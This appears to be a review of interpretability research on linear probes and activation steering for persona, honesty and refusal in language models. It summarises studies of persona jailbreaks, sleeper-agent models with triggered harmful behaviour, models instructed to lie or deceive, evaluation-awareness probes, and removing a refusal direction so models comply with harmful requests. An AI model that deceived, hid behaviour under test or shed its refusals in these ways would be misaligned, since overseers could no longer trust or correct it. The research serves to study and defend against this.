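### A two-number example

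Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, h = (a, b), and the label y is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. Both numbers contain the label plus independent noise, but b is the cleaner copy:

a = y + noise with a standard deviation of 1

b = y + noise with a standard deviation of 0.1

The rest of the model does not use b and refuses whenever a is above 0, so it refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones.

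A classifier that saw only a would be right 84% of the time, while one that saw only b would almost never be wrong. The best linear probe weights each number by the gap between its two averages divided by its variance. The gap is 2 in both cases, but the variances are 1 and 0.01, so b gets a hundred times as much weight:

score = a + 100b.

A harmful request might have h = (0.8, 1.05). The probe gives it a score of 105.8 and labels it harmful, and the model refuses. If a researcher changes b to −1, the score drops to −99.2 and the probe's label flips, but the model still refuses. If the researcher changes a to −0.8 instead, the score barely changes, to 104.2, but the model complies.

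The probe would do better if the labels recorded the model's own behaviour, as Jalal-Kamali's did, since in this example *a* predicts refusals perfectly and *b* is right only 84% of the time. Such labels wouldn't completely fix the problem, because a block could also write a clean copy of the decision that no later block reads.

The residual stream of a real model has plenty of room for numbers like b. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

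### Control tasks and selectivity

Much of this critique dates from 2019 to 2021, when researchers mostly probed for grammar rather than character. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's high score reflects the model or only the probe's own ability to learn. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

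For comparison they invented a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for instance. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives their results in percentage points. The control scores in the last two rows are calculated from the other columns.

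| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe made it barely more accurate but far better at memorising, which is one reason later researchers have mostly preferred linear probes. Probes on the model's layer 1 were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on layer 2, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from layer 1, and that probes use it to guess the part of speech. So slightly higher probe accuracy at one layer may show only that this kind of shortcut is easier there.

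*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective method. The paper therefore questions the assumption behind control tasks that random tags can't be in the activations. The activations contain word identity, which determines the tag, so a high control score doesn't necessarily mean that the probe learned the tags entirely by itself.

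The method also suits single words best. Belinkov notes that its application to properties of whole sentences is less clear, and a persona usually extends over a whole reply. Jalal-Kamali's shuffled labels are a more limited check because they follow no rule that a probe could apply to new examples. They therefore can't show how accurate a probe could be by relying on a shortcut.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to reasoning. Its probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B predict whether patching in an activation from the model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All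 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, with an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen. A similar control for persona could give each system prompt a random label, to measure how much a probe gains from recognising the prompt.

### Removing a property from the activations

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether a model uses it, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it from BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Removing many directions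 makes predictions worse regardless of what those directions represent, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
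| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well from BERT's representations, but BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was removed. Removing part-of-speech information lowered its accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for removing random directions. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship in general, so the phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence that a model may not use a trait that probes can read.

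Even that result depends on the task. In these tests, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing the phrase boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by about 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. So a model may ignore a property in one task and make some use of it in another.

They also removed properties from one layer at a time. When the word was hidden, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 (a relative depth of 0.25) and at layer 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. A researcher relying on probes alone would have missed layer 3.

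Belinkov's 2021 review brings these findings together. It describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so the models had no use for it. Probes could still learn to predict the property. The review also covers a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for whether a verb should be singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences that tested verb number. Probes therefore do sometimes find information that a model uses, but probing alone can't show whether a model uses what a probe finds.

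Both methods are still in use. Barez and colleagues recommend that every probing study report control tasks and test causal relevance, for instance by amnesic probing or activation patching. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) applies the repeated removal procedure to personas in Llama 3 8B, though it does so to find directions that strengthen or weaken a persona.

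### Wording, system prompts and format

In persona and refusal studies, other features of the text often reveal the label. Harmful requests, for example, may differ from harmless ones in vocabulary or phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last layer's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, and accuracy was above 98% on new requests from the same datasets. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, usually scored above 95%.

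The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. For one set of requests, the Llama 3.1 8B classifier correctly labelled only 20.6% of the rewritten versions as harmless. That rose to 96.0% after GPT-4o also paraphrased them, so the classifier had apparently learned how harmful requests are usually worded. Classifiers also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

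Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy fell on unfamiliar datasets, from 99.5% to 29.0% in one test on Llama 3.1 8B. This result is less conclusive than it looks because that test set contained only harmful requests. A shift in the classifier's scores relative to its cut-off could cause the drop even if the classifier still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. An AUROC on a mixed set would have shown whether it did.

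For personas, the system prompt is the most common cue that can make a trait readable whether or not the model uses it. Lu and colleagues computed vectors for 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", by taking the difference in mean activations between prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. They kept only traits for which the two kinds of prompt produced clearly different replies. This makes it more likely that the vectors reflect behaviour, but they could also reflect the instruction, which is still in the context and differs between the two groups.

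*Neural Transparency* (2025) tests its persona vectors with system prompts that call for a trait at five levels of strength. The vector scores rose with the level for most traits, and the paper presents this as validation. But a vector that only detected how strongly the prompt was worded would pass the same test. Wording can also affect the direction that researchers extract. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, changing one verb in the prompt, from "uses emojis" to "likes emojis", slightly changed how strongly the resulting direction altered the persona.

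In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 7B real requests for advice from Reddit without naming the persona. They used human replies to decide whether each situation called for support, a challenge or practical help. Given six attempts, the instruction-tuned model produced at least one suitable reply in 97.2% of the situations that called for support, but in only 7.9% of those that called for a challenge. Yet linear probes on the prompt identified the suitable approach more accurately than the replies expressed it. Training the model to imitate human replies could make the approach easier to decode while making the advice worse. These results show a gap between what probes can read and what the model uses in its ordinary behaviour, although the probes may have relied partly on topic, since people tend to get different kinds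 of advice about different problems.

A probe can also pick up on the format of a prompt instead of the trait it was trained to detect. Some researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, using benchmark questions as examples of tests and ordinary chat messages as examples of normal use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B and then rewrote the chat messages as benchmark-style questions, such as multiple choice. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. When Devbunova gave the messages a formal academic tone but no benchmark structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

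The error was nearly constant across the network: 94.3% at layer 8 and 94.6% at layer 31. So checking that a probe works at many layers does not guard against this kind of mistake. When Devbunova trained a probe on both formats in both categories, the error fell to 7.2%. Even then, the probe may have been recognising where the text came from, because all the "normal use" examples began as messages from the same chat dataset. The probe also classified none of the prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as tests.

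### Why an untrained baseline is needed

Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions across 39 released checkpoints from the training of OLMo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they took the difference in mean activations at layer 15 between harmful requests in seven categories, such as violence and privacy violation, and harmless instructions. Near initialisation, when the weights were still essentially random, the directions already separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher. The researchers had expected the AUROC to rise as the model learned.

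A linear probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones even in a random network, which has learned nothing about harm. The network assigns each word a fixed random vector. Attention with random weights mixes the vectors of earlier words fairly evenly, so traces of every word reach the later positions. If harmful requests often contain "steal" or "weapon" and harmless ones rarely do, the two groups will have different average vectors, and the probe can use that difference to separate them.

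Maruyama and Pace checked this by having a language model paraphrase the test requests. This lowered the AUROC near initialisation to about 0.6 to 0.8, and it gradually improved with training. They also tried the datasets from Wang and colleagues, in which harmful requests and their harmless versions share a structure. On these, the random network scored close to chance, at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and the scores rose more steadily during training. That increase is better evidence of learning than a score that starts at its maximum.

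An untrained baseline therefore shows how much of a probe's success comes from the dataset alone. In the ELMo experiments above, a linear probe on an untrained network reached 96.3%, 0.3 points below the same kind of probe on layer 2 of the trained model. To study depth, researchers can run the same probe at every layer of a randomly initialised copy and plot accuracy by layer for both models. If the two curves are nearly the same, the trained model's curve is little evidence about what the model has learned. The smaller Llama in Jalal-Kamali's study served a similar purpose.

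A gap between the curves still doesn't show that the model uses the trait. In the OLMo study, Maruyama and Pace steered the final model with directions from six checkpoints. Directions from late in pretraining had modest effects, and those from the later instruction-training stages had much larger ones, even though the original AUROC was near its ceiling throughout. This may be partly because the model's internal coordinates changed during training, so an old direction no longer represented the same thing.

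### A case where probes miss what matters

Probes can also score poorly on activations that strongly affect a model's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found examples in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into squares and processes each one as a token. An extra summary token collects information from the others and supplies the final answer. The researchers had trained the 12-layer network to count black shapes, from 1 to 10, and it made no errors on their test images.

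One experiment compared an image containing shapes A and B with one containing only A. Copying the activation for shape A from the two-shape image into the one-shape image shouldn't matter if it represents only shape A, since that shape is already there. In the middle layers, however, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, and copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. Yet probes could predict the count only weakly from the shape tokens at those layers. In the final layers, probes on these tokens were over 90% accurate, but copying the activations had no effect. Probes could also read the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token's activation changed the answer only in the last layers.

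| Token and depth | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shape token, middle layers | Weak | Changes it |
| Shape token, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| Summary token, middle layers | Above 90% | None |
| Summary token, final layers | High | Changes it |

Huang and Chang's tentative explanation is that attention is still moving information from the shapes to the summary token in the middle layers and has finished by the end. A copy of the count that reaches a shape token too late would therefore not be passed on to the summary token. Likewise, after a language model's last layer, only the final token's activation determines the next token, so a trait that a probe reads from an earlier token at that point can't affect the model's choice.

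The middle-layer result is less certain. Patching replaced everything at the shape's position, not just the information about the count, and the probes were linear, so they could have missed a count stored in another form. When there were more shapes, patching often moved the answer towards the right number without reaching it. Huang and Chang take this as a sign that the middle-layer information is imprecise. The network is small and specialised, so the study shows that the mismatch can occur, but not that it is common in large language models.

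### What probes are still good for

A detector can warn that a model is about to misbehave without identifying which activations cause the misbehaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appears, such as a particular year. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a direction from simple pairs of text in which an assistant says that it is, or isn't, doing something dangerous. The direction identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. They attributed this to the trigger changing the activations so much that many different directions can detect it. If so, the direction could work as a detector without being the one that produces the behaviour.

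A monitor still needs the correlation it relies on to hold on new inputs, and the harmfulness classifiers show how easily that can fail. Restricting which directions a probe can use may help. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) had models play different characters, found the main directions along which their activations varied, and trained probes for deception and sycophancy using only those directions. These probes generalized better to other datasets than probes trained on the full activations.

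Probes can also help researchers decide where to intervene, and they take little compute. One pass through the model provides activations at every layer, while a steering experiment has to generate and judge new replies for each layer and strength. Barez and colleagues consider probing most useful for generating hypotheses to test by intervention. But a search limited to the best-scoring layers would have missed the middle-layer shape tokens in the counting network. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in three small pretrained models, where probe accuracy peaked several layers later than the damage from ablation. Researchers who use probes to narrow the search should therefore include some layers with unremarkable scores.

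Finally, a model may use a trait that a probe detects even if intervening on that trait has no effect. Suppose the model in the two-number example refused if either a or b was above 0. Setting b to 0 on a harmful request would usually change nothing, because a would trigger the refusal by itself. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use b.

Jiang found something similar in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string so far contains an odd number of 1s. In one pretrained model, ablating the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. But in every case Jiang tested, a new probe trained after such an ablation was as accurate as the first, so the information was still there. When Jiang kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance, the two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy, compared with under 3%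 when Jiang removed the same number of random directions. This method can miss information in nonlinear form or remove related information as well.

The same doubt applies to Jayabahu's failure to make the trained Gemma truthful by steering. The model may never use the direction that predicts the bit. Or it may use that direction but read the bit again from the system prompt at later layers, which would undo the steering. Blocking attention to that part of the prompt while steering would help show which explanation is right.

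## Steering persona, assistant identity and honesty at different depths

In steering experiments on persona and honesty, researchers have found clear effects at relative depths from about 0.3 to 0.9. But most either fixed the depth in advance or kept the layers that gave the most useful result, so their layer numbers are weaker evidence about where a trait is located than they may seem.

### The Assistant Axis

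Lu and colleagues studied what separates the default assistant from the other characters a model can play, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another model, they listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each target model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model rated whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers discarded replies that were out of character. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens in the remaining replies, with separate averages for full and partial performances. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

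Between 4 and 19 principal components accounted for 70% of the variation in these vectors, depending on the model. The first component had characters such as the bard, ghost and leviathan at one end and the evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The roles' positions along this component were much the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair.

The default assistant was at one extreme of this component. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, its average activation was only 0.03 from an end. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly, at every layer:

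axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the fully played role vectors.

The cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.60 at every layer of all three models, and above 0.71 at the middle layer. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity near 0, so these two agree substantially, although 0.60 is still an angle of about 53 degrees. The contrast between the assistant and other characters is therefore a major source of variation at every depth, but this doesn't show which layer matters to behaviour.

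### Steering at the middle layer

To test how the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added multiples of it at a middle layer, at every token. They first used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually play while still identifying as an AI. Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to abandon that identity. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally said it was Qwen, a language model. After steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, while Llama took on human and nonhuman ones about equally often. Under the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose.

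The second test used 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Each assigned the model a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. The jailbreaks produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Steering towards the assistant greatly reduced these replies. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, so the axis is not just a refusal direction. More often, the model gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage.

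The researchers also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which had no assistant training, using axes from the instruction-tuned versions. They gave each model an opening such as "My job is to" and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering towards the assistant produced more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant gets much of its character from helpful human figures the model learned about in pretraining, and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, later.

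They also report that the principal components of base Gemma's role vectors were nearly identical to those of the instruction-tuned version. But both versions processed the same replies, which would make the components more alike regardless of what the models had learned. The steering result is better evidence because it shows that the direction already affects what the base model writes.

The axis is therefore causally effective at the middle layer, but that may not be the best layer to steer, since these experiments did not compare it with others.

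### Activation capping

Constant steering might make a model less capable, and a model may need correcting only occasionally. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while helping with code, but moved away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Lu and colleagues therefore designed activation capping, which changes an activation only if it falls below a threshold τ on the axis:

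h′ = h − v̂ · min(v̂ᵀh − τ, 0).

Here v̂ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and v̂ᵀh is the activation's position along it. Suppose v̂ = (1, 0) and the threshold τ is 5. An activation of (3, 4) has a position of 3, which is 2 below the threshold. The minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so capping changes the activation to (5, 4). An activation of (7, 4) is 2 above the threshold. The minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so capping leaves it unchanged. Despite its name, capping sets a lower limit on the position. Ordinary steering with α = 2 would have moved both activations, to (5, 4) and (9, 4).

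The researchers chose τ from the positions of 912,000 earlier replies, some in the default character and others not. Of the four thresholds they tried, the 25th percentile gave the best results. They report that this is roughly the average position of the assistant's ordinary replies. If so, capping must also adjust the many ordinary activations that fall below that average. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, describes capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour alone. That may describe its effect on replies better than its effect on activations.

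To choose the layers, Lu and colleagues tried blocks of 4, 8 or 16 adjacent layers in Qwen and 8, 16 or 24 in Llama, centred at different depths. They scored each setting on the jailbreaks and on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen (relative depth 0.72 to 0.83) and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama (0.70 to 0.89). These settings cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark performance overall. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same evaluations to choose the settings and to report the results.

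These ranges gave the best trade-off between safety and capability in the sweep, which doesn't show that the assistant's identity is located there. A block of earlier layers might control the persona just as strongly but give a worse trade-off because capping it makes the model worse at maths. Capping also had to cover several layers at once to have a useful effect, possibly because later layers can compensate for a change at a single layer. The result therefore can't be assigned to any one layer within the block.

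Two other findings from the study count against the simple reading. Steering worked at the middle layer, around layer 32 in Qwen and 40 in Llama, well before either capped block begins. When the researchers capped along the first principal component instead of the axis, most of the best settings were in earlier layers, although this capping prevented fewer harmful replies. The best layers to cap therefore depend on the direction as well as the model.

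### Features that bring back the assistant

A follow-up study, *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found an effect on assistant identity much earlier in the network. The team steered individual SAE features at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. They collected activations while the model answered as itself, played one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog) or wrote a story. Filtering out features that were rarely active or that followed the exact wording of the prompt left 108 to 225 per layer to steer.

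Four features, all at layer 9 (relative depth 0.26), brought back the full assistant in the middle of a role-play or story. With one of them, the model described how someone should play the character instead of playing it. Three of the four worked after the model had replied in character, but only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message. Features at later layers more often changed the tone or brought in a character's subject matter. The number of features that introduced a particular concept, such as animals or teaching, rose from 2 at layer 9 to 24 at layer 17 and 42 at layer 22.

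This suggests that the model determines who is speaking before it determines how that speaker talks. But four features in a small model are weak evidence for this order. Each layer also has its own SAE, so Danilov and colleagues could have missed an equivalent feature at layer 17.

They left out layer 29, at a relative depth of 0.85, because steering there had little effect on the text in early tests. That depth is within the block of layers that Lu and colleagues capped in Llama. The results are compatible because steering one feature at one layer is a much smaller intervention than holding 16 layers above a threshold.

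### Personality at five layers

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 7B one layer at a time, at five depths, with a coefficient of 1. They used difference-in-means vectors for both poles of each Big Five trait, such as outgoing and solitary for extraversion. A judge model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the replies expressed each trait. The table gives the average over all ten poles and the scores for two of them. The unsteered average is calculated from the published scores.

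| Layer | Relative depth | Average of ten poles | Outgoing | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 49.4 | 45.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 50.5 | 48.3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 0.54 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 17.5 |

Layer 20 had the highest average and the highest score for eight of the ten poles. The exceptions were dependable and calm, which scored above 93 without any steering and so had little room to rise. Carelessness accounts for nearly half of layer 20's lead over layer 15, but without it layer 20 still averages 69.9 to layer 15's 61.5.

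The peak is wider than it looks in the table. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues steered the model towards being outgoing at each layer from 18 to 22, and the extraversion score was between 80.1 and 85.0 at all five. Steering is therefore effective across at least relative depths 0.64 to 0.79, and layer 20 is only slightly better than its neighbours.

This is some of the clearest evidence that the depth of steering matters for personality. Its main limitation is that it used only one steering strength, a coefficient of 1, which may disturb the model more at layer 20 than at layer 5. Stronger steering at layer 5 might have had more effect, or might only have made the text incoherent. The comparison also measured only how strongly the trait appeared in the text, whereas Lu and colleagues chose their layers partly to protect other abilities.

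The probing studies above found that instructed personality becomes readable by a relative depth of about 0.4 in models of this size. But steering at layer 10 of Qwen, a relative depth of 0.36, raised the average by less than 4 points.

### Truth directions in earlier work

By 2023, researchers were testing honesty interventions at particular layers. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA 2 models a few statements labelled true or false, then one to label. In one pair of prompts, the last statement was either that Toronto is in Canada (true) or that Chicago is in Canada (false). They patched activations from the true version into the false version, one token and one layer at a time.

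Three groups of activations had an effect. The first was at the city's name and probably represented the city. The second was at the statement's last word and full stop, and Marks and Tegmark suggest that it stores whether the statement is true. The third was at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers, the second group extended to layer 15, a relative depth of 0.38. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary, so the location depended on the content even within one model.

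They then steered this middle group of activations along several truth directions. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model labels false statements true as confidently as it labels real truths. In the 13B model, they took directions from statements about cities and tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 for making the model label false statements true and 0.90 for the reverse. The direction from a logistic regression probe scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. The choice of direction can therefore determine whether steering the same layers has a strong or weak effect.

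These experiments concern a model's judgement of a statement in its prompt, not its honesty towards a user.

### Steering a model that has been told to lie

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied lying in a model's own answers. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to lie in response to factual questions, and set the outputs of selected blocks to zero to see which ones it needed for lying. Much of the preparation for the lie took place at a few formatting tokens between the question and the reply. Zeroing the feed-forward blocks at these tokens, five layers at a time, made the model much worse at lying when the zeroed layers were roughly within layers 1 to 15, and it often told the truth instead. Doing the same when the model was supposed to answer truthfully did little harm, so general damage is a less likely explanation.

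Blocking attention showed the sequence in more detail. The formatting tokens took in information about the subject of the question at around layer 10 and the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. The last token before the reply then took in the result at around layer 13. A small number of attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, moved most of this information.

The researchers steered the model at layers 10 to 15 together (relative depth 0.31 to 0.47), using the main direction of difference between paired prompts. There were 200 pairs, each with one prompt asking for a lie and one asking for the truth. When the model was instructed to lie, steering towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%. Steering the other way reduced it to 0%. Full steering towards honesty lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, only slightly, from 61.3%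 to 59.7%.

Huan and colleagues chose these layers because of the zeroing results and because the direction there separated the lying prompt from the honest one in all 200 pairs, not by steering at each layer. The separation tests only whether lying can be read from a layer, and the signal they read along the lying direction was strongest later, at layers 15 to 30. They interpret the later layers as polishing a lie that the model has already formed, which is plausible, but they did not steer those layers for comparison.

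### Comparing single layers with several

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, did try different layers and strengths. They used the MASK benchmark, which first elicits a model's belief with a neutral prompt and then uses another prompt to pressure it to say something else. An answer counts as honest if it matches the stated belief. On a quarter of the benchmark, the best single layer for Llama 3.1 8B was layer 10, at a relative depth of 0.31, which is at the edge of the range that Huan and colleagues had steered.

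They compared the best single layer with a method that spreads the push over many layers, with the strength at layer ℓ given by

α(ℓ) = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²).

The strength is greatest at layer μ and falls off on both sides at a rate set by σ. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, for example, layer 16 gets the full strength, layers 12 and 20 get 61% of it, and layers 8 and 24 get 14%. This method beat both single-layer steering and no steering in six of the seven models. The table gives the honesty scores reported for four of them.

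| Model | No steering | Best single layer | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | – | 38.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

In both of these Qwen models, steering at a layer chosen for its score on part of the benchmark made the model less honest on the full benchmark. In Mistral, steering one layer worked better than steering many. Góral and colleagues also held the total steering strength constant in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and changed only how they divided it among the layers. The bell-shaped schedule did better than an even spread, a random spread or a block around the best single layer. The effect of steering therefore depends on how its strength is distributed across layers as well as on the total, and a search for one best layer can miss this.

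*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steered layers 19 to 32 together on prompts where a model might deceive without being told to. With a coefficient of 1, the average deception score rose from 6.2 to 45.9, while coherence fell only from 100 to 93. With a coefficient of 1.5, deception dropped back to 29.0 and coherence fell to 68. Since a modest increase in strength can reverse the trend, comparing layers at one fixed strength may favour whichever layer that strength suits.

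In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) found that a deception direction could be read from a model but not used to steer it. Probes on Qwen 2.5 1.5B separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer. But adding the direction to honest runs produced incoherent text and no convincing lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive runs never restored the truth in another eight. The test is small, and all the lying prompts used the same fictional framing, so the probes may have detected the framing rather than deception. That would also explain why the direction failed to produce lies.

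### The depths side by side

The table lists where each intervention took place and how the researchers chose the layers.

| Study | Trait and model | Relative depth | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, steering | Assistant identity, three models | About 0.5 | Fixed in advance |
| Lu and colleagues, capping | Assistant identity, Qwen 3 32B | 0.72–0.83 | Best trade-off between safety and capability |
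| Lu and colleagues, capping | Assistant identity, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.70–0.89 | Best trade-off between safety and capability |
| Danilov and colleagues | Assistant identity, Gemma 3 4B | 0.26 | Strongest features among three layers |
| Feng and colleagues | Personality, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | Best of five layers |
| Marks and Tegmark | Truth of a statement, LLaMA 2 13B | Up to 0.38 | Patching |
| Huan and colleagues | Honesty, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31–0.47 | Zeroing blocks and separating prompts |
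| Góral and colleagues | Honesty, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | Best single layer in a sweep |

In the table, honesty responds to intervention at earlier layers than personality does, but this may be mostly a difference between model families. The honesty and truth results all come from Llama models, while the personality result comes from Qwen. When Huan and colleagues repeated their zeroing experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, the layers that mattered for lying were later than in Llama. They give the range as layers 13 to 23 in one place and 10 to 20 in another, which together cover relative depths from 0.36 to 0.82. Both ranges include layer 20, where Feng and colleagues found the strongest effect on personality in the same model.

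## At which layers refusal responds to intervention

Researchers have changed whether a model refuses by intervening at layers from about a quarter of the way through the network to the last. The range is this wide partly because some studies report the layer where they found a direction, while others report the layer where they applied it. Studies also differ in which token they measure and which kind of refusal they study.

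### The layer a direction comes from

Most of this work builds on Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction they selected for each model greatly reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests. Adding it at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

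| Models | Chosen layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | 15 of 24, 17 of 32, 23 of 40, 62 of 80 | 0.63, 0.53, 0.58, 0.78 |
| Yi 6B, 34B | 20 of 32, 37 of 60 | 0.63, 0.62 |
| Gemma 2B, 7B | 10 of 18, 14 of 28 | 0.56, 0.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, 13B, 70B | 14 of 32, 26 of 40, 21 of 80 | 0.44, 0.65, 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B, 70B | 12 of 32, 25 of 80 | 0.38, 0.31 |

These layers are numbered from 0. The median relative depth is 0.56. The lowest, 0.26, and the highest, 0.78, come from models of about the same size.

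The upper end of the range is partly due to a rule that excluded the last fifth of each network. Arditi and colleagues set this rule because a direction there might represent only the first word of a refusal, such as "I". In Qwen 72B, the last layer they allowed was 63 and they chose 62, so the best layer might have been later without the rule.

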